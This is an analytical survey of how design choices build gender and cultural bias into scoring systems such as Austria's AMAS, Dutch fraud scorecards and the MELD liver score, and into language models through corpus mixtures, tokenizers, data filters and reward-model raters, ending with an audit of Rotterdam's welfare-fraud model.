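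AMAS counted care duties only for women. If the woman in the example looks after children, her sum falls to 0.42 and her chance to 60%. If the man does, his chance stays at 67%.

The arithmetic in the documentation confirms this. Holl and colleagues describe a table with one row for every combination of categories, and give its size as 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 50 × 5 = 81,000. The product is actually 108,000, and 81,000 is correct only if gender and care duties together have three categories (men, women with care duties and women without) instead of four.

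According to Allhutter and colleagues, the president of the AMS justified counting care duties only for women with data that showed little effect of these duties on men's job prospects. If so, a separate weight for men would have been close to zero and harmless. Leaving it out built the assumption into the model, so later data could not correct it. The omission can also distort the weight for gender. Suppose that care duties really do lower men's sums by 0.15 and that 20% of men have them. The average for men is then about 0.03 lower than it would be without such duties, so a true gender effect of −0.17 would appear as −0.14. A single father with a predicted chance of 67% also goes into the high-chance group and gets less help than he may need.

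The cultural variables are less conspicuous. Being a citizen of a country outside the EU lowers the sum by only 0.05, but living in a region of type 4 lowers it by 0.83. The developers sorted regions by the ratio of people becoming unemployed to people starting work. Allhutter and colleagues warn that region type can become a proxy for ethnicity where minorities live in poorer districts. It also contains information about local jobs, so it isn't obvious that the AMS should have dropped it. An auditor would need to know how much accuracy the variable adds and how much its effect differs between people of different origins, but the documentation includes neither figure.

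Missing records affect migrants too. The model described above requires four continuous years in the Austrian insurance system, so someone who spent those years working in another country has a gap in the records. AMAS handled people with such gaps through separate models for migrants, young adults and people with fragmented careers, including those returning to work after a long absence. This is a reasonable approach, since a gap in the records does not mean that a person was idle. But Allhutter and colleagues point out that the AMS never explained how it decided who had a "migration background", although that decision determined which weights applied.

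### A test on young job seekers

Achterhold and colleagues tested the separate model for young adults. They reconstructed it from published figures and applied it to data on 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, before AMAS existed. They kept 30% of the data, about 200 people, for the evaluation.

The model classified 67% of the young people correctly. A rule that predicted failure for everyone would have been right almost as often, because about 66% of those in the study did not meet the 90-day target. Half of the people the model placed in the high-chance group did not meet it either.

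The errors fell mostly on women. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people not meeting the target whom the model placed in the high-chance group, was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. These people would have lost support they needed. In the young adults' model, the weight for "female" is +0.20, the opposite sign from the −0.14 that caused the outcry. A record that gives a man a 64% chance gives a woman 68%, which puts her over the threshold. If she has a child, a weight of −1.05 for care duties, which again applies only to women, lowers her chance to 43%. Several correction methods narrowed the gap between women and men.

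The size of that gap is uncertain. The published rates imply that the model placed only about 20 of the 200 people in the high-chance group, almost all of them women, and was wrong about 10 of them. The reconstruction may also contain an error, because Achterhold and colleagues describe their weights as base-10 logarithms of the published odds ratios, but logistic regression requires natural logarithms, which are 2.3 times as large. If they used the weights as printed, the real model would have placed more people above 66%, and the effect on the gap is unknown.

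Allhutter and colleagues report that the AMS also planned to give people under 25 full support whatever their group, so the women in this age range would not have lost support through the model's mistakes. The evaluation is good evidence that this part of AMAS predicted poorly and erred unequally, but it can't show how the system would have treated older women.

AMAS never went into full operation. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, and a federal court overturned the ban that December. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, sent the case back on appeal. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the federal court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025, because advisers kept the final decision, and left the authority only an extraordinary appeal.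 VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in 2020, losing about 2.5 million euros, and will not revive it despite the ruling. The ruling concerned data protection law and does not settle whether the weights were fair.

### Points set by hand

Whatever their faults, AMAS's weights came from data, and outsiders could compare its predictions with what happened to people. Neither was true of the Dutch *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard), a spreadsheet with a script that rated benefit claimants' risk of fraud. More than a hundred municipalities used it over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Claimants scored points based on facts such as past work as a taxi driver, level of education and residence in a poor neighbourhood. People with high scores often faced extra checks, including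 unannounced home visits.

Lighthouse Reports found no scientific evidence behind the variables or their weights, and no outsider had ever validated the calculations. Officials had to judge for themselves whether some variables, such as "risk neighbourhood", applied. *Fraudescorekaart meldpunt*, a report by the Dutch trade union FNV, lists former builders and hairdressers among the people the scorecard could mark as suspects. These occupations are obvious proxies for gender, and a neighbourhood can be a proxy for origin. Such proxies make unequal scores likely, but they don't show which groups were disadvantaged overall, because points for one variable can offset points for another.

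The card produced separate scores for six kinds of fraud. FNV invited claimants to enter their details into Lighthouse Reports' online reconstruction, and 165 responded. In the cases FNV describes, scores for cohabitation fraud (claiming benefits as a single person while sharing a household) range from 252 to 5,610. A parent who lived alone with three children scored 1,803. These people chose to respond, so their experiences may not be typical, but their scores illustrate a weakness of points set by hand, which is that they don't correspond to a probability of fraud. If AMAS gives a thousand people a 67% chance of finding work and only half find it, the model is wrong. An auditor can't test a score of 5,610 in that way, but could still check whether people with higher scores broke the rules more often if someone collected the outcomes.

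Errors were also hard to correct. The same scoring was built into a program called DPS-Matrix, described in a 2011 government guide that the online dossier *Binnenlands Bestuur* reproduces. Municipalities could adjust some of the rules that estimated a claimant's chance of finding work, but not the rules for fraud risk. National use of the original card ended in 2020, after a scandal over childcare benefits made officials worry about appearances. Some municipalities kept using DPS-Matrix until journalists contacted them in 2022, and Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority later demanded an explanation.

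A fitting procedure can correct a developer's intuition. AMAS's fitted weights raise the score for repeated unemployment, whereas someone setting them by hand would probably have deducted points. A young man from the model's reference group has a 52% chance if he has no earlier registrations, but 89% if he registered in three or four of the past four years. If he also worked less than 75% of that time, his chance is still 79%. One possible reason is that many of these people are seasonal workers whom employers take back every year.

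Developers who fit a model's weights to data still have to choose its variables well. Rotterdam trained its fraud score on past cases, and Lighthouse Reports found that the score rose for people with poor Dutch language skills.

### One creatinine weight for both sexes

A developer also has to decide whether to use the same weights for all groups. Using the same weights assumes that a given value of a variable means the same thing for everyone. That assumption was false for women in the score that ranks Americans waiting for a liver transplant.

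The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score estimates how likely a patient is to die within about three months, and patients with higher scores generally receive offers of donated livers first. For two decades it relied on blood tests and did not include gender. One of the tests measures creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and the kidneys remove. A high level suggests kidney failure. Women have less muscle on average and produce less creatinine, so a woman can have a lower reading than a man with the same kidney damage. Because MELD gave creatinine the same weight for women and men, it understated how ill such a woman was.

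Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021), in *MELD 3.0*, fitted a new version to data on patients who had joined the American waiting list between 2016 and 2018. They added gender and albumin, a protein that the liver makes:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 × (female)
+ 4.56 × ln(bilirubin)
+ 0.82 × (137 − sodium)
− 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin)
+ 9.09 × ln(INR)
+ 11.14 × ln(creatinine)
+ 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin)
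− 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine)
+ 6

INR measures how slowly blood clots, and "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The formula limits its input values. For instance, it treats creatinine below 1.0 as 1.0 and above 3.0 as 3.0.

Suppose a man and a woman have equally damaged kidneys, but his creatinine is 1.5 and hers is 1.2. Both have an albumin level of 3.5, so the two albumin terms are zero. Creatinine adds 11.14 × ln(1.5) = 4.5 points to his score and 11.14 × ln(1.2) = 2.0 points to hers, a difference of about 2.5. The new term adds 1.33 points to her score, which makes up a little over half of that difference.

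The correction is incomplete for her because it is an average. Every woman on the list receives the same 1.33 points, including those whose kidneys work well and whose scores the creatinine test did not lower. A separate creatinine weight for women, or a direct measure of kidney function, would better match the correction to each woman's need. The fixed addition is simpler, but its size was fitted to the deaths in the data, so it may also reflect differences between women and men other than creatinine.

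The older score ranked women below men who were no sicker, yet it would have passed a counterfactual test for gender because changing a patient's recorded gender didn't change the score. MELD 3.0 fails that test, since the same change shifts the score by 1.33 points. Leaving gender out was the biased choice here, and the developers could see this only because they compared the scores with deaths on the waiting list, a target that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or spending.

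MELD 3.0 was only slightly more accurate overall than the older score. In pairs of patients where one died sooner, the older score ranked that patient higher 86.2% of the time, and MELD 3.0 did so 86.9% of the time. Patients at greatest risk benefited more. MELD 3.0 moved a net 8.8% of those who died into a higher priority band, and women gained the most. In a simulation of the whole allocation system, it reduced deaths on the waiting list from 7,850 to 7,788, a drop of slightly less than 1%.

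The American transplant system adopted MELD 3.0 in July 2023. Women could still receive fewer transplants than men even if the score measured their illness perfectly, because many women are too small to receive a liver from a large donor.

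## Choosing the text a language model learns from

Most of the gender and cultural assumptions in a language model enter through its developers' decisions about how much text to take from each language, how to split that text into tokens, which documents to filter out and whose ratings to use in post-training. The developers have no short list of variables to include or leave out.

Researchers can study a decision about training text by training several models that differ only in that decision. This shows the decision's effect, but training is expensive, so the models usually have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones. Researchers can also examine a finished corpus or model and infer how earlier decisions shaped it. This method can be used on larger models, but it often can't separate the effect of one decision from that of another.

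### How much text from each language

English dominates most training corpora, but its share varies widely. About 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training text, are in English. English made up about 90% of the corpus for Meta's Llama 2, as Takase and Honda note in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026).

Since 2025, several open projects have published the shares of different languages in their training text. *MrBERT* (2026) lists token counts for a multilingual model that reads and classifies text but doesn't write it. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss language model whose corpus covers 1,811 languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Latvian company's model for 34 European languages and also gives approximate shares for EuroLLM, another European model.

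| Model | English | Other languages | Code, mathematics and paired translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrBERT | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Apertus, first training stage | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| EuroLLM | 50% | 50% | not listed separately |
| TildeOpen | 20% | 62% | 18% |

The languages grouped in the column for other languages have very different shares. In EuroLLM, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese make up 27% of the data, six large languages such as Chinese and Russian make up another 14%, and all remaining European languages make up 9%. Irish makes up 0.01% of MrBERT's corpus.

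At the low end, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that languages other than Chinese and English make up 4% of the corpus for an open model with a trillion parameters. Its developers found in experiments that this mixture improved performance in the other languages without lowering it in Chinese and English, but that lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic or Japanese, could lower Chinese and English performance considerably. They therefore set the amount of Arabic partly by its effect on Chinese and English scores. Protecting those scores is a decision about whom the model should serve, though a reasonable one for a product aimed at Chinese and English speakers.

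Many developers don't publish how much of their training text is in each language, so outsiders have to estimate it. Takase and Honda had each of several open models generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, then identified the language of each text. By this measure, the models' training corpora had a much larger share of English than Common Crawl. For Llama 2, whose language shares Meta had published, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). This doesn't prove that the estimated shares are accurate, so the method is better evidence that the corpora had more English than Common Crawl than it is for any exact percentage.

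#### The sampling rule

Developers can change the natural proportions with a simple rule. If language i has nᵢ tokens of available text, its share of training is

share of language i = nᵢᵃ / (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + nₖᵃ)

where k is the number of languages and the developers choose a, usually between 0 and 1. At a = 1, every language keeps its natural share. At a = 0, all languages get the same share. Many papers give a "temperature" instead, which is 1/a, so a temperature of 3.3 means that a is about 0.3.

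Suppose that three languages have 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens of text and that the developers train on 1,000 billion tokens in total.

| | a = 1 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest language | 90% | 80.5% | 56.8% |
| Share of the middle language | 9% | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| Share of the smallest language | 1% | 3.4% | 14.7% |
| Times the model reads the smallest language's text | 1 | 3.4 | 14.7 |

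At a = 0.3, the smallest language gets 147 billion tokens of training from 10 billion tokens of text, so the model reads that text nearly 15 times. More than a third of the largest language's text goes unused. Repetition helps at first, but eventually the model memorises passages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The model also rereads every spam page and badly scanned document in a small collection.

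*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares models trained on Wikipedia with the parameter *a* set to about 0.7 and 0.3. It measures perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. With the smaller *a*, perplexity fell from 3.55 to 3.22 for the smallest language and rose from 7.47 to 8.42 for one of the large languages. No value of *a* is neutral, because changing it shifts quality between groups of speakers.

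Limiting how often training text is repeated protects against memorisation, but it leaves a very small language with almost no text. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text up to about 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion tokens but Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, only from 0.01 to 0.03 billion. English has 397 billion.

#### Share or amount

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, varying the share of English in the training data from 0 to 100%.

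With the total held at 100 billion tokens, the average penalty on other languages stayed about level until English reached 40% of the text, then rose. With other languages kept at 90 billion tokens and English added on top, the penalty hardly changed, even when English made up 60%. The amount of text in a language matters more than its share. Four per cent of a 20-trillion-token corpus is 800 billion tokens, more than TildeOpen's developers had for all languages other than English, French and German. A published percentage is therefore weak evidence of design bias unless the size of the corpus is also known.

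Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. With natural shares, performance in the original 25 stayed stable. With a at about 0.3, the penalty rose by up to 0.1, which they attribute to noisy text in the smallest languages. The model trained with this setting also scored lower on English tests (about 43%, compared with 50% for natural shares), although both models had read 40 billion tokens of English. The researchers suggest that English benefits from related languages such as German, which get more text under natural shares. That explanation is incomplete, because with 25 languages the two models predicted English text almost equally well (penalties of 2.675 and 2.678).

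A model's knowledge of a culture also seems to depend on how much text in that culture's language it was trained on. Takase and Honda compared open models on maths problems in Japanese and on questions about Japan. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 solved 76% of the maths problems but correctly answered only 27% of the questions in one Japanese quiz. Sarashina2.2, which has 3 billion parameters and much more Japanese in its corpus, scored 60% on the maths and 52% on the quiz. Across the models, scores on the questions about Japan rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation used to train on Japanese text doubled.

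These models came from different developers and differ in many ways, and the trend explains only 57% of the variation in scores. But Llama 3.1's score on the same quiz rose from 31% to 58% after additional training centred on Japanese, which strengthens the case. A model trained mostly on English can therefore do well on translated maths tests but poorly on questions about the country whose language it is using.

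#### Translated text

Developers can also add training text by translating existing text. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that the last training phase of a newer EuroLLM model included machine translations of Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic educational text. The translations were into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese and Russian, which already have plenty of text, but not into Irish or Maltese, official EU languages that have very little.

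A model trained on translated text learns the words and grammar of one language but the subject matter of another. A Finnish version of an American guide to filing taxes, for example, would teach it Finnish vocabulary and American tax law. Poor translations also teach unnatural Finnish. Bergmanis and colleagues looked through the 300 most common web domains for each language and removed sources of low-quality machine translation.

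Bergmanis and colleagues point out that translated exams keep their American context, so they added national exams in the original languages. Translated exams alone can hide the cultural assumptions a model learns from translated text. A model trained on translated American text may do well on a translated American exam and badly on a Finnish one. It is uncertain how much the translated training text affects results. The newer EuroLLM model differs from its predecessor in size, data and training schedule, so comparing the two can't isolate what the translations contributed.

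### Why a sentence costs more tokens in some languages

Even with equal amounts of text, the tokenizer would treat languages differently. Most tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter or vowel sign takes three, so "hello" is 5 bytes and "नमस्ते" (namaste) is 18. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging neighbouring bytes that often occur together. Lee, Qorib and colleagues explain in *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) that a mostly English sample favours merges that build English words. Many Hindi words never become single tokens because the vocabulary fills up first.

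The usual measure is the number of tokens in a translation divided by the number in the English original, so a value of 2 means the translation has twice as many tokens. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted the tokens in both versions of about 2,000 professionally translated news sentences.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5) | Google Gemma 3 | Meta Llama 3 | DeepSeek | Alibaba Qwen3 | Mistral |
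|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

The ratios partly follow the developers' home markets. Chinese has its lowest ratios with the two Chinese companies' tokenizers, and French has its lowest with that of Mistral, a French company. Some of the gap also comes from the length of the text. Serval found that the French translations had 18% more characters than the English originals. French also needed 15% more tokens per character with OpenAI's tokenizer, and multiplying the two increases (1.18 × 1.15) gives the ratio of 1.36.

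A change of tokenizer shows the effect of developers' choices more clearly. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer but only 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. Hindi had not changed, so most of the earlier gap was design bias. OpenAI had doubled the vocabulary to about 200,000 tokens, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary 50% larger than GPT-4's, yet it still needs 4.43 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English.

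Serval tested the influence of the sample by training tokenizers that differed only in their mix of French and English. Raising French from none to a quarter of the sample cut the French ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to three quarters reduced French tokens by only 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. A modest share of the sample is therefore enough to remove most of a language's avoidable extra tokens, at least when there are only two languages.

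When a tokenizer covers dozens of languages, there is less room in its vocabulary for each one. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that small languages in Latin script generally have low token counts relative to English, while those in other scripts have high ones. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

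Languages written in Latin script can also have high ratios. Using OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer, Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, measured ratios of 6.8 for Amharic, which has its own script, and 3.1 for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many accents. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba had the highest ratio of the languages it tested with that tokenizer. Câmara and Serval both develop competing tokenizers and so have an interest in showing large gaps, but anyone can repeat their counts for the public tokenizers.

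#### Price and space

Companies usually charge by the token, so at the same price per token, the ratio also multiplies the price. It also reduces how much text fits in the context window, the limit on how many tokens a model can take in at once. With Qwen3's tokenizer, a 128,000-token window holds only as much news in Hindi as 28,000 tokens hold in English.

Long conversations can widen the cost gap between French and English, because many systems send the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by 5,000 tokens per turn in English, or 7,050 in French at Gemma 3's French-to-English token ratio of 1.41. Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the input was up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 when it was longer. The French conversation reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those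 turns, French cost about 2.8 times as much, because it used 1.41 times as many tokens at twice the price. Many companies offer discounted storage of earlier turns, which would reduce the absolute cost.

Free models can also need more tokens for other languages than for English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* reports that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with those of the free models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A school in Bangladesh that ran a free model on its own computers to save money would need more memory and processing for a page of Bengali than for the same page in English.

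The ratio doesn't show which company is cheapest, because some tokenizers produce more tokens than others in every language. The one in Anthropic's 2026 Claude models split Serval's English sentences into 84,000 tokens, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000. Its French ratio of 1.45 is typical, but it split the French text into 122,000 tokens, compared with 71,000 for Mistral's. A French speaker who wants to compare prices needs to know what each company charges for a whole document.

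#### Accuracy

Extra tokens may make a model less accurate, but this is less certain. Serval cites research on 16 African languages in which having more tokens per word was associated with lower accuracy. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, so either could be the cause.

Lee and colleagues separated the two by training four models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 100 million sentences in eleven languages, most of them Southeast Asian. One model used a standard tokenizer, which had an average ratio of 1.73. Another used a "parity-aware" tokenizer, which at each step makes the merge that most helps the language with the worst compression. This lowered the average ratio to 1.24, but none of the multilingual test scores rose.

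| Test | Standard tokenizer | Parity-aware tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (chance: 33%) | 40.6% | 40.4% |
| Cause and effect (chance: 50%) | 61.0% | 58.7% |
| Choosing the ending of a story (chance: 50%) | 57.2% | 56.7% |
| Translation from English (BLEU score, 0 to 100) | 13.4 | 11.4 |

A third tokenizer, built around meaningful parts of words, also had a low ratio and did best on the first test and on translation. But its model did little better than chance on the story test, and it took 300 hours to train, compared with 68 for the standard one. Fairer token counts would therefore lower many speakers' bills but might not improve the answers they get. The tests used short passages, so they would not have shown the disadvantage of a smaller context window. The models were also small, and several scores were close to chance.

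### Which documents count as good

Web archives contain so much spam and repetition that almost every developer filters them. A quality classifier learns which words and patterns distinguish examples of good text, such as encyclopedia articles, from ordinary web text. Developers often keep only the highest-scoring 10% of documents.

Filtering documents by score can exclude a dialect even if nobody thinks badly of it. Suppose that scores for documents in standard English and in a dialect follow bell curves of the same width, but the dialect's average is half a standard deviation lower because its words are rarer in encyclopedias. A threshold that keeps 10% of the standard documents will keep less than 4% of the dialect documents. A stricter threshold would make the dialect an even smaller share of the remaining text.

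Gururangan and co-authors (2022) applied the kind of quality filter used for GPT-3 to American high-school newspapers and found that it favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an example of how developers' values can enter a model through their definition of quality.

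#### African American Language in training corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language (AAL), also known as African American English, in 12 open corpora. These made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only educational text.

The researchers also compared versions of C4, a widely used web corpus, with and without a block list. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language (AAL). It also changed the kind of AAL that remained. Omitting a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most frequent AAL feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards.

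They then ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of texts classified as AAL and as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. Two of the three exceptions had learned from Wikipedia as an example of good writing, although Wikipedia contains very little AAL. Developers therefore have to test how a filter affects a dialect, because they can't predict the effect from the text the filter learned from alone.

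The classifier behind these figures was often wrong. Three native speakers of AAL judged 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found AAL features in 45% of the texts where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter comparison used texts the classifier was at least 80% confident about, so it may partly show that filters remove lists of names. The comparison is good evidence that filters remove text associated with Black American culture, but weaker evidence about how they treat everyday AAL.

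Weaker filters would not necessarily produce a fairer picture of AAL speakers. The judges thought that 51% of the texts with AAL features in filtered C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertising posts in which companies imitated AAL. About 12% of the documents classified as AAL overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which don't show how people talk to an assistant. Deas and colleagues trained no models, so any effect on a model's understanding of AAL is an inference.

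#### Filters for offensive content

Other filters remove documents for their subject matter, which can introduce gender bias as well as cultural bias. Apertus's developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. The training examples included hostility based on gender and sexuality. Such a classifier may also give a high score to a woman's account of harassment, because it shares vocabulary with the abuse. Removing a fixed 5% also takes the same proportion from a language with little abuse as from one with a lot.

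TildeOpen's developers wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of their model. After removing known propaganda sites, they grouped the remaining Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian text. Filtering by keyword can't separate propaganda about gay people from what gay Russians write about their own lives, so the model may have learned less about gay people in Russian than in its other languages.

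#### Using an English standard for other languages

Most quality classifiers were developed for English, so developers of multilingual models have to decide how to filter text in other languages. Apertus's developers applied quality classifiers to only 20 languages other than English and took a random sample of the rest. This avoids imposing a foreign standard on about 1,800 languages but leaves their spam in place. EuroLLM's developers translated English texts labelled for quality into other languages and trained a classifier on the translations.

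A third method is to collect good examples in each language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists reference texts for this purpose, including 15.0 million in English, 6.3 million in Japanese and 5.9 million in Arabic. Well over 95% of the texts in each of these languages come from a single collection, so the judgments of the people who assembled it affect what counts as good in all three languages.

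Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, tested whether selecting text by an English standard harms a model's knowledge of other regions. They used a language model to translate about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with an existing English classifier for educational value. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original documents, so that new documents could be scored without translation. They kept the top-scoring 10% in each language.

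They trained models on the selected text and compared them with models trained on text chosen by a filter that had learned from good examples in many languages. They also tested a version of their own filter trained only on English.

| Filter | Regional exam questions, average of four models with 1 billion parameters | Cultural questions, model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted English filter | 36.0% | 61.6% |
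| Multilingual filter | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| English-only version | 35.3% | 59.3% |

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting an English classifier doesn't in itself introduce regional or cultural bias, provided the original classifier is unbiased. That condition matters because an English classifier could score American subjects higher in every language, and a faithful adaptation would preserve that bias. The comparison also involves only filtered text, so it shows that one filter is about as good as another for cultural knowledge, but not what either removed.

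The test with the larger model was also mild, because the researchers started from a model already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and used their selected text only for the last 63 billion, less than 1% of its training. The results for individual countries are too noisy to support conclusions. On questions about Japan, the model with the adapted filter scored 72%, compared with 79% for the multilingual one, and on questions about China it scored 58%, compared with 54%. The percentages are consistent with 53 questions about Japan and 59 about China, so the gaps amount to four questions and two questions, respectively.

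The smaller models are more informative because the researchers trained them from scratch on the selected text, in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese. These models showed no loss from the adapted filter. However, all four languages have plenty of text, and the result may not hold for languages in which machine translation is poor.

### Whose preferences the reward model learns

In post-training, the reward model has to turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into scores. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

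p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. This is the same curve as in logistic regression, and the penalty is again −ln(p) when the rater chose A. If 65% of raters choose A, the penalty is smallest when r_A − r_B = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.

The choice of raters determines what counts as good manners, as an invented example shows. A user asks how to turn down a dinner invitation from a manager. Answer A suggests a friendly but plain no, and answer B suggests an indirect excuse. In one country 75% of people prefer A, and in another 25% do. If 80 of 100 raters come from the first country and the other 20 from the second, 60 + 5 = 65 of them will choose A, and A's score will be 0.62 higher than B's. If the proportions are reversed, 15 + 20 = 35 will choose A, and its score will be 0.62 lower than B's, even though the answers and the fitting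 procedure are the same.

In the next step, the answer most raters prefer can become the one the model gives almost every time. If the developers keep only the answer with the highest score, a model based on the first group of raters will always recommend the plain no, although 35% of those raters preferred the excuse. Training a language model to give high-scoring answers has a similar effect, though developers usually limit how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

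EuroLLM's developers had several open models answer each request and kept the answer that an existing reward model, Skywork-Gemma2-27B, scored highest. They therefore adopted the preferences built into someone else's reward model. A company that picks a reward model is indirectly choosing raters, even if it hires none itself. About 60% of EuroLLM's post-training data was in English and 20% in other languages, and the rest was code, mathematics and science.

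Labels depend on the instructions raters receive as well as on who is recruited. Ziems and colleagues note that raters supply the judgments, while managers and clients often decide which values should take priority. A rater who speaks a dialect at home may mark it down at work if the guidelines ask for "professional" language. Hiring more speakers of the dialect would then make little difference. Santy and colleagues found that labels tend to match the views of people similar to the raters, which shows the influence of recruitment but provides little evidence about the influence of guidelines.

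The clearest experiment on dialect, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025), gave reward models matched texts in African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the AAL texts, frequently gave those texts lower scores, and favoured replies in White Mainstream English even when the user had written in AAL. Some of the AAL texts were machine translations, so awkward wording may also have lowered their scores.

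Mire and co-authors tested finished reward models, so they couldn't tell how much of the bias came from the raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model trained on a filtered corpus, and that model may already have given African American Language (AAL) low scores before any rater saw an answer. To separate the raters' effect from the language model's, a developer would have to start from the same language model, fit one reward model to each of two groups' ratings, and compare the scores. Comparing reward models fitted to ratings from the same raters under different guidelines would measure the effect of the instructions.

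## Testing a scoring model for gender and cultural bias

A scoring model is easier to test than a language model because it has a fixed list of variables and gives each person a single number. An auditor can list the model's assumptions, examine its target, read its weights, run counterfactual tests, compare error rates between groups, and refit the model with different design choices. Later steps generally require more resources. The first two need only documents, while the last needs the training data, the outcomes and a lot of computing time.

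Outsiders seldom get that far with a real system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions by a public employment system, notes that there is little evidence about how such systems behave in use. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to obtain a welfare-fraud model complete with its code and data. It made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons but accidentally included it in the source code of a file of charts.

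Rotterdam developed the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to show bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. People could lose their benefits over even a small error.

### Assumptions and target

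For each variable, an auditor first writes down why a developer might expect it to predict the outcome and which groups it could stand in for. Rotterdam's model had 315 variables, about 20 of them on language. Others recorded gender, the length of the person's last relationship, whether they played sports, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. One variable stored the person's language as a numerical code, from a list of 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and Rotterdam admitted it didn't know what this meant.

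Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the list of variables alone would have revealed the model's bias before the city used it. They connect the variables on motherhood, partners and language to older Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare. The list shows that the developers let gender and likely proxies for origin into the score, and anyone could have objected to that in 2017. But it doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the score, or by how much. The variable for being single turned out to have little effect, and people whose recorded language was Turkish were underrepresented among those with high scores. Van Schie and her co-authors also wrote after Lighthouse Reports had published its results, so their analysis doesn't test how well a reader could have predicted those results.

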